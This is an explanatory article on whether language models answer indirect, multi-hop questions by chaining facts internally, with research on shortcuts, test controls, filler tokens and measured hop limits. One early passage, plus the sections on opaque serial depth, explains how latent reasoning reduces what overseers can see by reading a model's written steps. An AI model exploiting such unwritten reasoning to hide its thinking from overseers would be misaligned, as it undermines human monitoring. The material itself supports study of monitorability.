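# Do language models answer indirect questions by chaining facts from their training data, and is that reasoning?

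## What is an indirect question, and how might a model answer it?

An indirect question describes its subject without naming it. To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person works out that the state is Texas and then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires combining two one-hop facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Dallas is the starting entity. Texas, which the two facts share but the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity.

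Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often complete such sentences correctly without writing out any steps. They may first identify Texas, or they may recall "Austin" directly. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if a model recalls the answer directly, correcting the simpler facts behind it will never be enough, because the correction won't change the stored answer. And if a model can join facts without writing anything down, people who supervise it by reading its written steps see less of its thinking. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) links this worry to recent advances in what leading models can do without such steps.

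### Four routes to "Austin"

The shortest way for a model to answer is to recall a direct link between a name in the question and the answer. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, and a model trained on those documents may have learned to link the two names. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sentence about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The proper way to reach the answer, the United States, is to first identify the year as 1984. But the actress's name and "United States" may occur together so often that the model doesn't need the year. Sometimes part of a name is enough, as when the word "Washington" in "University of Washington" gives away the university's country.

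A model can also guess, which requires even less. In an American setting, "the capital of the state" must be one of fifty cities, so a model that favors the ones most common in its training text will sometimes answer Austin without using the word Dallas. In the Olympics example, "United States" is a reasonable guess after "the country of", whoever the sentence is about. Stored links and guesses are both shortcuts, meaning ways to reach the right answer without using the bridge entity.

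Chaining, also called composition, is the route a person would take, and a little notation helps to pin it down. Treat a relation *r* as a function that maps one entity to another. Write e₀ for the starting entity, here Dallas, r₁ for "the state containing" and r₂ for "the capital of". Then

e₁ = r₁(e₀) = Texas

is the bridge entity, and the answer is

r₂(e₁) = r₂(r₁(e₀)) = Austin.

A three-hop question adds another relation on the outside, r₃(r₂(r₁(e₀))), and so on. The notation assumes that each relation has one answer, but real relations can have several (there is also a Dallas in Oregon, whose capital is Salem), so Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used only cases with a single answer or one clearly best-known answer. A model chains if it computes something that stands for e₁ and then uses it to get r₂(e₁). The formula describes only the question, and any of the other routes can produce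 the same output.

The remaining route is less intuitive. Several associations, each too weak to settle the matter, may add up to the right answer without any ordered chain. Suppose that the word "Dallas" raises the score of everything Texan, while "the capital of the state" raises the score of every state capital. With invented numbers:

| Candidate | Push from "Dallas" | Push from "the capital of the state" | Total |
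|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Houston | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neither source of evidence ranks Austin first, but their sum does. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8b, a small research model, when it completed one-hop sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components raised the scores of facts about the Colosseum, and others raised the scores of country names in general, largely regardless of the subject. One component of the first kind raised the score of "basketball" even when the correct completion was Michael Jordan's country.

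That evidence covers only one-hop facts. For longer questions, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related account, in which early stages of the computation recall many relevant facts and later stages select the answer from them. The distinction between these accounts and chaining is not sharp. If "Dallas" raises the score of Austin only because the model has already represented Texas, the model is still using the bridge entity.

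A model can use more than one route at once. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways, some of which do little more than match words that often occur side by side. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They found a two-step path and a shortcut operating together.

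### Inside a language model

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This favours a correct prediction however the model reached it. If a stored link gives "Austin" as reliably as a chain does, next-token prediction does not directly favour the chain.

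Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and then updates these states in a stack of layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, write the update for the token at position *i* in layer *l* as

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

The new state is the old one plus two contributions. The attention part, *a*, adds information from the states of earlier tokens and from the token's own previous state. The MLP part, *m* (for multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network), works on one position at a time. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, so weak contributions from different places can add up to favor the same answer. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for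 every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

Language models seem to do much of their factual recall in the MLP layers. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when the hidden state represents the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP layer can add several associated facts together, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, opened in 1937 and was designed by Joseph Strauss. Only one of these facts will be needed. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the early and middle layers enrich the subject's state in this way, and attention does most of the extraction of the needed fact at the last position.

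The idea that MLP layers store facts is a decent rule of thumb with known exceptions. Choe and colleagues tested it across 17 models. They obscured the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restored the model's internal activity one part at a time to see which part brought back the right answer. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more. However, cutting those attention layers in the usual way barely changed the outcome, and only a stronger intervention that blocked their output entirely agreed with the first test.

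A model might use these parts to complete the Dallas sentence by chaining facts. At the token "Dallas", early layers would add information associated with Dallas, including Texas. Attention would carry Texas to the final token, "is", along with the information that the answer should be a capital. A later layer, given Texas and "capital", would add Austin.

In this account, the facts come from the model's weights. A model can also combine facts given in the prompt, which is generally easier. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues use the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the prompt first states that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula, the model can find the answer by connecting words in the prompt. Without those statements, it has to retrieve both facts from what it learned in training, which is part of what researchers call out-of-context reasoning.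 The prompt may still contain worked examples that show the form of the answer, provided they do not supply the facts in question.

### Why written steps make a difference

A chain inside one forward pass has to fit within the model's layers. Texas must be present in the hidden states before a later layer can use it to retrieve Austin, and that later layer must have access to the fact about the capital of Texas. If the model identifies Texas too late, or can look up state capitals only in its lower layers, the chain fails even though the weights contain both facts. The number of layers varies even between models of similar size. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has only 16, while the older GPT-2 XL has 48. A longer prompt does not give the chain more layers to use, because within a pass information can move up the layers or across to later tokens, but never back down.

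A model can avoid this limit by writing out the steps. If it writes "Texas", that word becomes part of the input to a new pass, so the lowest layers can use a result that took the whole stack to compute. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and they call computation without them latent. If a model with *L* layers writes *k* tokens before its answer, the computation can pass through up to (*k* + 1) × *L* layers in sequence, instead of *L*.

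*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the latent part by the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. Length is counted in elementary arithmetic operations that must happen one after another. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper limits of 4,490 steps at one billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so a model 27 times the size has a limit only 2.6 times as high. Looking up a single fact takes a great many of these steps, so the limits don't directly measure how many hops a model can make.

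Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a similar measure in a standard transformer,

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where *d* is the length of the hidden state, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Take a model with 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Doubling the length of the hidden state adds only 128 steps, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in openly available models has grown slowly over recent years, and that none of those that write out a chain of thought exceeds 17,000.

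In some newer designs, a model's depth depends less on its size. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes one released in July 2026, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications in each pass. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used looping for part of its model Astra. Raschka thought this highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it; the company's chief scientist said only that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a looped model has a set number of loops, a latent chain must still fit into a fixed, though larger, number of layer applications. Other experimental designs go further and feed a hidden state back into the model in place of a written word, which allows long chains of computation without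 any written steps to read.

### The compositionality gap

A model may answer both one-hop questions correctly and still get the two-hop question wrong. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = (cases with every one-hop fact right but the indirect question wrong) ÷ (cases with every one-hop fact right).

If a model can name the state each of 100 cities is in and the capital of each of those states, but correctly completes only 60 of the corresponding indirect sentences, its gap is 40%. The calculation includes only cities for which the model knows both facts, so the gap excludes failures caused by not knowing one of them.

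Ofir Press and colleagues documented the gap in a paper released in 2022 and published in 2023. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press's team gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts they could supply separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the exercise with later models. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. Writing out steps helped by varying amounts. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its ordinary counterpart. These averages cover four tasks, and only two of them concern facts about the world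 (the capital of a park's country and the birth year of a book's author). The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite and for a number plus 100, doubled, so the averages are poor estimates of how often a model would fail on the Dallas question.

A model's weak grasp of the individual facts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, so that they controlled everything it learned. Its training data included every individual fact, but it still scored near chance on two-hop questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop statement during training.

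*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models got nearly every one-hop question right and 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions. Their typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that they began chaining the facts but didn't finish, though 20 questions is a small sample. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, got all 40 single facts right and answered 12 of the two-hop questions in one phrasing and 14 in another, so its gap was 40% or 30% depending on the wording.

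A small gap is weaker evidence of chaining than it may seem, because a model can also answer correctly from a stored link or by a lucky guess, without using the bridge entity. Press and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing questions that were unlikely to appear in any training text, but they relied on assumptions about what such text contains and did not count which names occur together. When Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked the questions against such counts, they found that many could be answered through shortcuts.

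## How can a chained answer be told from a memorised one or a guess?

A model can answer "Austin" by chaining facts, recalling a memorised answer or guessing, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did. Researchers testing for chaining therefore have to work out which shortcuts a model could have learned from its training text and remove the questions those shortcuts would answer. Ideally, a model could answer the remaining questions only by using the bridge entity. Tests differ a good deal in how close they come to this, which makes their scores hard to compare.

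### Kinds of shortcut

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a model can complete "Barack Obama was born in" without knowing where he was born. It can repeat a sentence it memorised whole. It can ignore the name and give the place that most often follows "was born in". Or it can ignore "was born in" and give the place that most often appears near Obama's name, which in the paper's example is Chicago.

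All three habits were studied on one-hop facts, but they carry over to indirect questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may guess a common capital, link Dallas directly with Austin, or recall a memorised quiz page that gives the answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds shortcuts based on the form of a problem. In arithmetic word problems, for example, some models act as if the order of the numbers never mattered. This works when every exercise follows the same template, but their accuracy collapses when the statements come in random order.

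Models often give answers that occur near the subject's name, but this alone doesn't prove that they rely on such pairings, because training texts also mention true facts often. The cleanest test would be to change how often the names appear together, retrain the model and compare. Since that costs too much for a large model, Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect from existing data with a standard formula from causal inference:

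P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

In the Obama case, X is whether a place is the one most often found with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that place, and Z is how often the two names occur together. The "do" means setting X by hand instead of observing it. The formula compares cases with the same Z, then averages over the values of Z. Elazar and colleagues found significant effects of these habits across 32 models, all of an older kind than today's chatbots. Their estimates depend on their own diagram of what influences what.

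In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often an indirect question's starting entity and its answer appear together in the English Wikipedia. They used 3,000 questions of two, three and four hops from an existing test set. For more than two thirds of the questions, the two names appeared together at least once. One question asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, and "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appeared together 25,834 times. But they found no text that mentions both Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, the answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

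Ju and colleagues also checked whether stored links, or shortcuts, survive when someone edits a single fact in a model. If an editor changes the host of the next Olympics from Japan to France, a model that relies on a stored link between the next Olympics and Asia will still name Asia as the host continent. In tests on two models, they attributed about 20% of failed edits to shortcuts. These failures became significantly rarer after they disabled the internal units they had tied to the shortcuts. This is better evidence than the counts, because it shows that removing the link changes what the model does. But roughly four fifths of the failures had other causes, so a wrong answer after an edit isn't enough to show that the model used a shortcut.

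### Five controls

The most basic control, already part of measuring the compositionality gap, is to ask for each fact separately. This excludes failures caused by a missing fact. It also identifies some correct answers that didn't come from chaining. If a model answers the indirect question correctly without knowing one of the facts, it can't have chained them, and Liu and colleagues treat such an answer as the sign of a shortcut. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of chaining in several languages, pairs the question "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" with separate questions about Harper's citizenship and the capital of Canada. Researchers don't always check both facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected questions that a model had answered correctly and confirmed that it knew the first fact, but did not require it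 to know the second.

A model that can state both facts may not have used them to answer the question, so researchers also delete part of the question and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Biran and colleagues did this with sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tried "The spouse of the performer is", which drops the starting entity. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming a famous spouse. They also tried "The spouse of Imagine is", which drops the first relation, to catch a direct link between the song and Ono. If either shortened sentence produced the right answer, they discarded the question for that model. Out of 82,020 questions, this removed from 7,964 (about 10%) for Pythia 12B to 11,686 (about 14%) for Llama 3 70B.

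Deleting words doesn't always expose a memorised answer. If a model memorised the complete statement that Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", removing a word may disrupt its recall as much as it would disrupt a chain. The question then passes the test even though the model recalled the answer whole.

To guard against memorised statements, researchers exclude questions whose starting entity and answer may have appeared together in training. A text that states the whole two-hop fact will usually contain both names, so if no training text contains both, the model can hardly have memorised the statement or learned a direct link. Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers search public collections of text instead, assuming that names rarely found together there are rarely found together in other collections too. Ju and colleagues found some support for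 this assumption. They compared how often names occurred together in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found a correlation of 0.74. That is good enough to identify pairs that often appear together, but it is less reassuring about rare pairs, since a single document missing from the public collection could contain the link.

Counting the documents that contain both names also rules out too many questions. A page that lists the largest cities in Texas mentions Dallas and Austin without stating which is the capital. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) uses this count to estimate how often a collection states a fact, and describes the method as widely used and reliable. Some overcounting is tolerable in a test of chaining because it removes usable questions but doesn't keep any that a model could answer by a shortcut.

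Excluding pairs does little against guessing, because a guess needs no link between the names. Researchers reduce the value of guessing by choosing relations with many possible answers. A model that always answers "Asia" when asked for a continent will be right fairly often, but a random guess at a state's capital succeeds only 2% of the time because there are fifty possible answers. The share of questions with the most common answer also matters. If 30% of the questions are about Texas, a model that always answers "Austin" scores 30%. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) kept the success rate of the most likely guess below 5% for both final and intermediate answers.

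The most drastic control is to invent the facts. If a researcher makes up a person, her employer and the employer's home town, no earlier document can have linked the person with the town. But the researcher must then teach the model these facts, often by further training, and facts added this way seem harder for models to combine than those they learned originally. Controlling the training data also doesn't guarantee that there are no shortcuts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) trained models on facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, and could therefore count the shortcuts exactly. In 528 of 6,133 two-hop test questions, a one-hop fact in the training set already linked the starting entity directly to the answer, so a model could score 8.6% without any chaining. The paper also calculated how well a model would do by always giving the most common answer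 of the right type, such as the most common occupation. Researchers can then compare a model's score with what shortcuts alone would achieve.

### A test built to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues combined most of these controls in SOCRATES, a test set of real facts (first posted in November 2024, published in July 2025). They couldn't see the training data of the models they wanted to test, so they searched large public collections of text for documents that contained both the starting entity and the answer, and excluded the pairs they found. They aimed to leave out any question whose two names might have appeared together in training, which is a stricter standard than leaving out only known cases.

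They first chose which relations to combine. Some combinations are unsuitable because the starting entity and the answer often appear together, as a singer's name and country do in almost any biography. Others link things that people have little reason to write about together, such as an actress and the country that hosted the Olympics in the year she was born. Within the combinations they chose, they selected individual facts and removed those where part of a name gave away the answer. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing, which they detected by deleting either the starting entity or the whole first hop. In the Olympics example, deleting the whole first hop leaves only "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". This removes more of the question than Biran and colleagues did, since it takes out the relation along with the entity.

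Yang and colleagues measured what they call latent composability, the share of indirect questions that a model answers correctly without written steps when it knows the single facts. It is the complement of the compositionality gap, measured on questions with the shortcuts removed. The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when it was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

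An average over the whole test would therefore mean little, because it would depend on the mix of questions. A model with those two scores would average 42.5% on equal numbers of country and year questions, and almost anything between 5% and 80% on other mixes. The published scores can't show why the model does better on country questions. One possible reason is that texts describe countries at length, giving their capitals, leaders and languages, but mostly mention a year as the date of something else, so a model gets less practice at starting from a year and retrieving a fact about it. Another is that more shortcuts may have survived in the country questions, because people and places tend to be mentioned near many things associated with their country.

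Yang and colleagues also let the models write out their steps, and the models did much better than they had without them. A model that can solve the Olympics question in writing understands the wording and can retrieve both facts as it answers, so its failure to answer at once must have something to do with joining the facts inside the network.

The scores come from models available in 2024, and newer models do much better on latent questions, including questions that Greenblatt built around numbers and years. But the results still show that models could chain some kinds of fact even after a serious attempt to remove the shortcuts, and that success with one kind of bridge entity is only weak evidence of success with another.

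### A worked calculation

Suppose that a model knows both facts behind each of 800 indirect questions, and that it answers 300 of those questions correctly. Its raw score is 300 ÷ 800 = 37.5%. Researchers now delete the starting entity from every question, and the model still gives the right answer in 120 of the 300 cases. They discard those 120 questions altogether, which leaves

(300 − 120) ÷ (800 − 120) = 180 ÷ 680 = 26.5%.

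The discarded questions leave both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Keeping them at the bottom would give 180 ÷ 800 = 22.5%, which treats all 120 as failures to chain. That is too strict, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still have chained its way to it. The figure of 26.5% rests on a more moderate assumption, which becomes visible if *c* stands for the share of questions that the model chains and *g* for the share it can guess. If guessable questions are neither easier nor harder to chain than the rest, then

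raw score = c + (1 − c) × g.

Here *g* is 120 ÷ 800 = 15%, and solving 0.375 = c + 0.15 × (1 − c) again gives c = 26.5%. Discarding the guessable questions therefore amounts to assuming that the model chained about 32 of the 120. If it chained all of them, the true figure would be 37.5%. Both figures assume that no other shortcut helped with the remaining 180.

Suppose the model always joined two facts correctly when it had recalled both, and that it recalled each fact 90% of the time, independently of the other. It would then have both facts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and give about 551 correct answers out of 680, instead of 180. Even if recall of the two facts weren't independent, it would have both at least 80% of the time. For independent recall alone to produce a score of 26.5%, the model would have to recall each fact only 51% of the time, although it gave every one of them correctly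 when asked directly.

Real models can fall just as far short. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models in a controlled setting until they answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly. If two-hop questions required only recalling two facts independently, the models would get about 94% of them right, but they failed on questions about people the training text had never mentioned in a two-hop context. So the shortfall comes mostly from joining the facts, or from recalling the second fact when the model has only an internal representation of the bridge entity rather than its written name.

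### What the filters can't settle

A search for two names can miss a document that links them. The same problem arises when developers try to keep test questions out of training data, since they often look for identical strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared sequences of eight words or word pieces and notes that it won't find a paraphrased or translated question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that most questions on the tests it examined had at least one reworded equivalent in the training data, and that standard filters removed few of these. Some developers now use better tools. For its post-training data, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined a measure of similarity in meaning with a second model that judged the most likely matches. This removed only about 0.09%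 of the samples, but those samples matched 6% of the test questions.

Searching for a pair of names misses fewer rewordings than searching for a sentence, because most rewordings will contain both "Dallas" and "Austin". It still misses text that calls one of them something else. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which removes facts from training data by deleting sentences that contain both names, gives the example of Stephen Hawking's fields of work. If the researchers list "cosmology" but forget "physics", the sentences linking Hawking to physics stay in. Nicknames and alternative spellings cause the same problem, as do pronouns if the search checks one sentence at a time.

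Translated pages are harder to rule out. An English search for "France" and "Paris" will also find French pages, since the names are spelled alike, but it won't find a Chinese page that states the same fact in Chinese characters. Models can carry what they learn from such pages into English. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained models on translated test questions and raised their scores on the originals without triggering the usual detectors. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) did the same with Arabic versions of a widely used knowledge test, and the English scores of all four models rose. Both studies exposed models to complete test questions, often more heavily than ordinary web text would, so they don't show that a stray foreign page linking an actress with an Olympic host would have the same effect. But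 they do mean that an English search that finds nothing can't prove a pair of names was absent from training.

The filters can also discard questions that a model did answer by chaining. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may have a direct link between the song and Ono, or it may have filled in the missing words, arrived at Lennon and then recalled his wife. The test counts both as shortcuts. Even a model that has a direct link may not depend on it. Liu and colleagues argue that direct recall and step-by-step recall can both contribute to an answer, with direct recall mattering more in weaker models and on harder questions. An available shortcut is therefore a reason to doubt that a correct answer was chained, but it doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut.

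Excluding pairs of names that often occur together probably skews the results, because those names tend to be famous, and models know the most about famous people and places. The remaining pairs are more obscure, and the model may know each fact only just well enough to pass the one-hop check. Researchers who use strict filters may therefore underestimate how often models chain facts in everyday use, where questions about Dallas are much more common than questions about Jerry Rivers.

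Even if a filter removed every guess and direct link, separate weak associations could still add up to the right answer. In the invented scores given earlier, neither "Dallas" nor "the capital of the state" was enough on its own to put Austin first. Deleting either part therefore makes the right answer disappear, and the question passes both deletion tests, as it would if the model had chained. Excluding names that occur together helps somewhat, because "Dallas" then can't raise Austin's score directly. It could still raise the score through other things associated with both cities, and we can't tell from the model's answers alone whether Texas is one of them.

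## How many steps can current models take without writing them down?

Language models have become much better at answering indirect questions without writing down the steps. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured the change by asking old and new models the same questions.

Greenblatt built the questions around whole numbers. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Numbers make good bridge entities because they link otherwise unrelated facts. Other questions use the number to identify a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an Oscar or a Nobel Prize in a particular year. A third hop might go from the state to its flower. For example, Alexander Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. He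 avoided descriptions almost as familiar as names, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because a model might recognise one without a separate lookup.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The meaningless text that Greenblatt added after each question helped Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro somewhat. Without it, Opus 4 answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%.

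Missing knowledge probably explains few of the failures. Greenblatt checked this with Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions and, when it could write out its reasoning, 96.8% of the full questions. When it couldn't, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

Accumulated error doesn't seem to explain the four-hop result either. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro correctly joined one fact to the next 60% of the time, whatever came before. It would then answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% it achieved. But it would also answer 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% of four-hop questions, and its actual score was far lower. The comparison is rough, since the longer questions draw on different facts. Still, the model seems to run out of something after three hops, and layers are the obvious candidate.

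Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply to make it answer at once, and he marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. But the service he used to reach the model may sometimes have failed to return that reasoning. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and a model that was using it should have done better on four-hop questions.

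### Adding facts up is easier than chaining them

A model has to take the steps of a chain in order, because it can't look up element 86 before it has the number 86. But if a question asks for Tesla's age at death plus the atomic number of carbon, the model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Greenblatt also tested models on sums, and they did better at adding a given number of recalled facts than at chaining the same number of hops, though by less than he had expected.

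Models do much worse when a question adds one more step after a sum. In January 2023 Leo Gao, another AI researcher, opened a prediction market on whether models would be able by 2026 to add the atomic number of uranium to Leonhard Euler's age at death without written steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the total right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro named the element 80% of the time with extra text after the question and 20% without. Opus 4.5 never named it in 128 attempts.

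Greenblatt found the same pattern across a larger set of similar questions. Opus 4.5 gave the correct sum 86% of the time but the correct element only 7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. Unlike the sum questions, the element questions leave out facts about atomic numbers, but this slight difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop. To name the element, a model has to finish the sum with enough layers left for another lookup.

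### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The extra text in Greenblatt's test was a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Researchers call such text filler tokens because it adds nothing to the question. The count raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped models about as much.

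Filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel, so it can look up one fact at one token and another fact elsewhere, but it doesn't give a chain any extra layers. Repeating the question may also help because a transformer can't look ahead. When it first reads "Tesla", it hasn't seen the rest of the question, but at every word of the second copy it can use the whole first copy.

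*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler than without, although transformers could learn to use it on certain tasks. The newer models might be responding to a hint in the prompt that the filler gave them extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on competition mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The score was still 51% when the filler was described in the prompt as a distraction, so the tokens themselves seem to matter.

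*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studies what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while they process filler. One task asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the model has to find the city first. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. On the simplest task, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

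The researchers then read the hidden states with the logit lens, which takes a state from partway through the network and converts it into likely tokens as if it were the final state. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

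A readable number might still play no part in the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether it did. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal record of the filler from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place among the model's candidates to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the task with two atomic numbers, they also copied only the 12 positions where the first number was readable. This had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

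Filler tokens, such as dots, do not seem to work as a disguised chain of thought. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in its hidden states just before the model wrote it. When the model was given dots instead, the values formed in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. This fits the idea that filler gives the model more room to compute but not more sequential steps, although the comparison covers only one task and relies on patterns visible in the hidden states.

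Brauer and colleagues also recovered intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They passed the most prominent tokens to another language model, which identified the right values in 82% to 94% of the cases that the first model had answered correctly. The intermediate results in all the tasks were single numbers or names, which the logit lens can show. The method may miss computation whose results have no convenient word.

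### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Every hop in Greenblatt's main test required a fact from the model's weights. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing the same kinds of chain with the facts either recalled from the weights or given in the prompt. The chains had up to six hops and were built from Wikidata, a public database. One two-hop question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*.

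The memory test included a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. The prompt test supplied the facts but gave every person, place and thing an invented name, so that memory was no help. It also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so a model couldn't find the answer just by looking for the only birth year in the text.

Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off, and gave detailed results for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron. With the facts in the prompt, these three answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. From memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

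The models still struggled with longer chains when the prompt supplied the facts. Kimi's score fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. At six hops, the other two did no better than chance. When the prompt used real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, the three scored between 36% and 71% at six hops, which was better than with the prompt or memory alone.

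A likely reason for the gap is that the prompt contains the bridge entity's name, so a model can match one sentence with the next. In the memory test, the model has to retrieve Steven Spielberg's birth year using only its internal representation of him.

Greenblatt saw a similar difference when he gave Opus 4.5 complete lookup tables for each hop. When he repeated the question and tables, it made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Every model he tried had failed at four-hop questions when working from memory.

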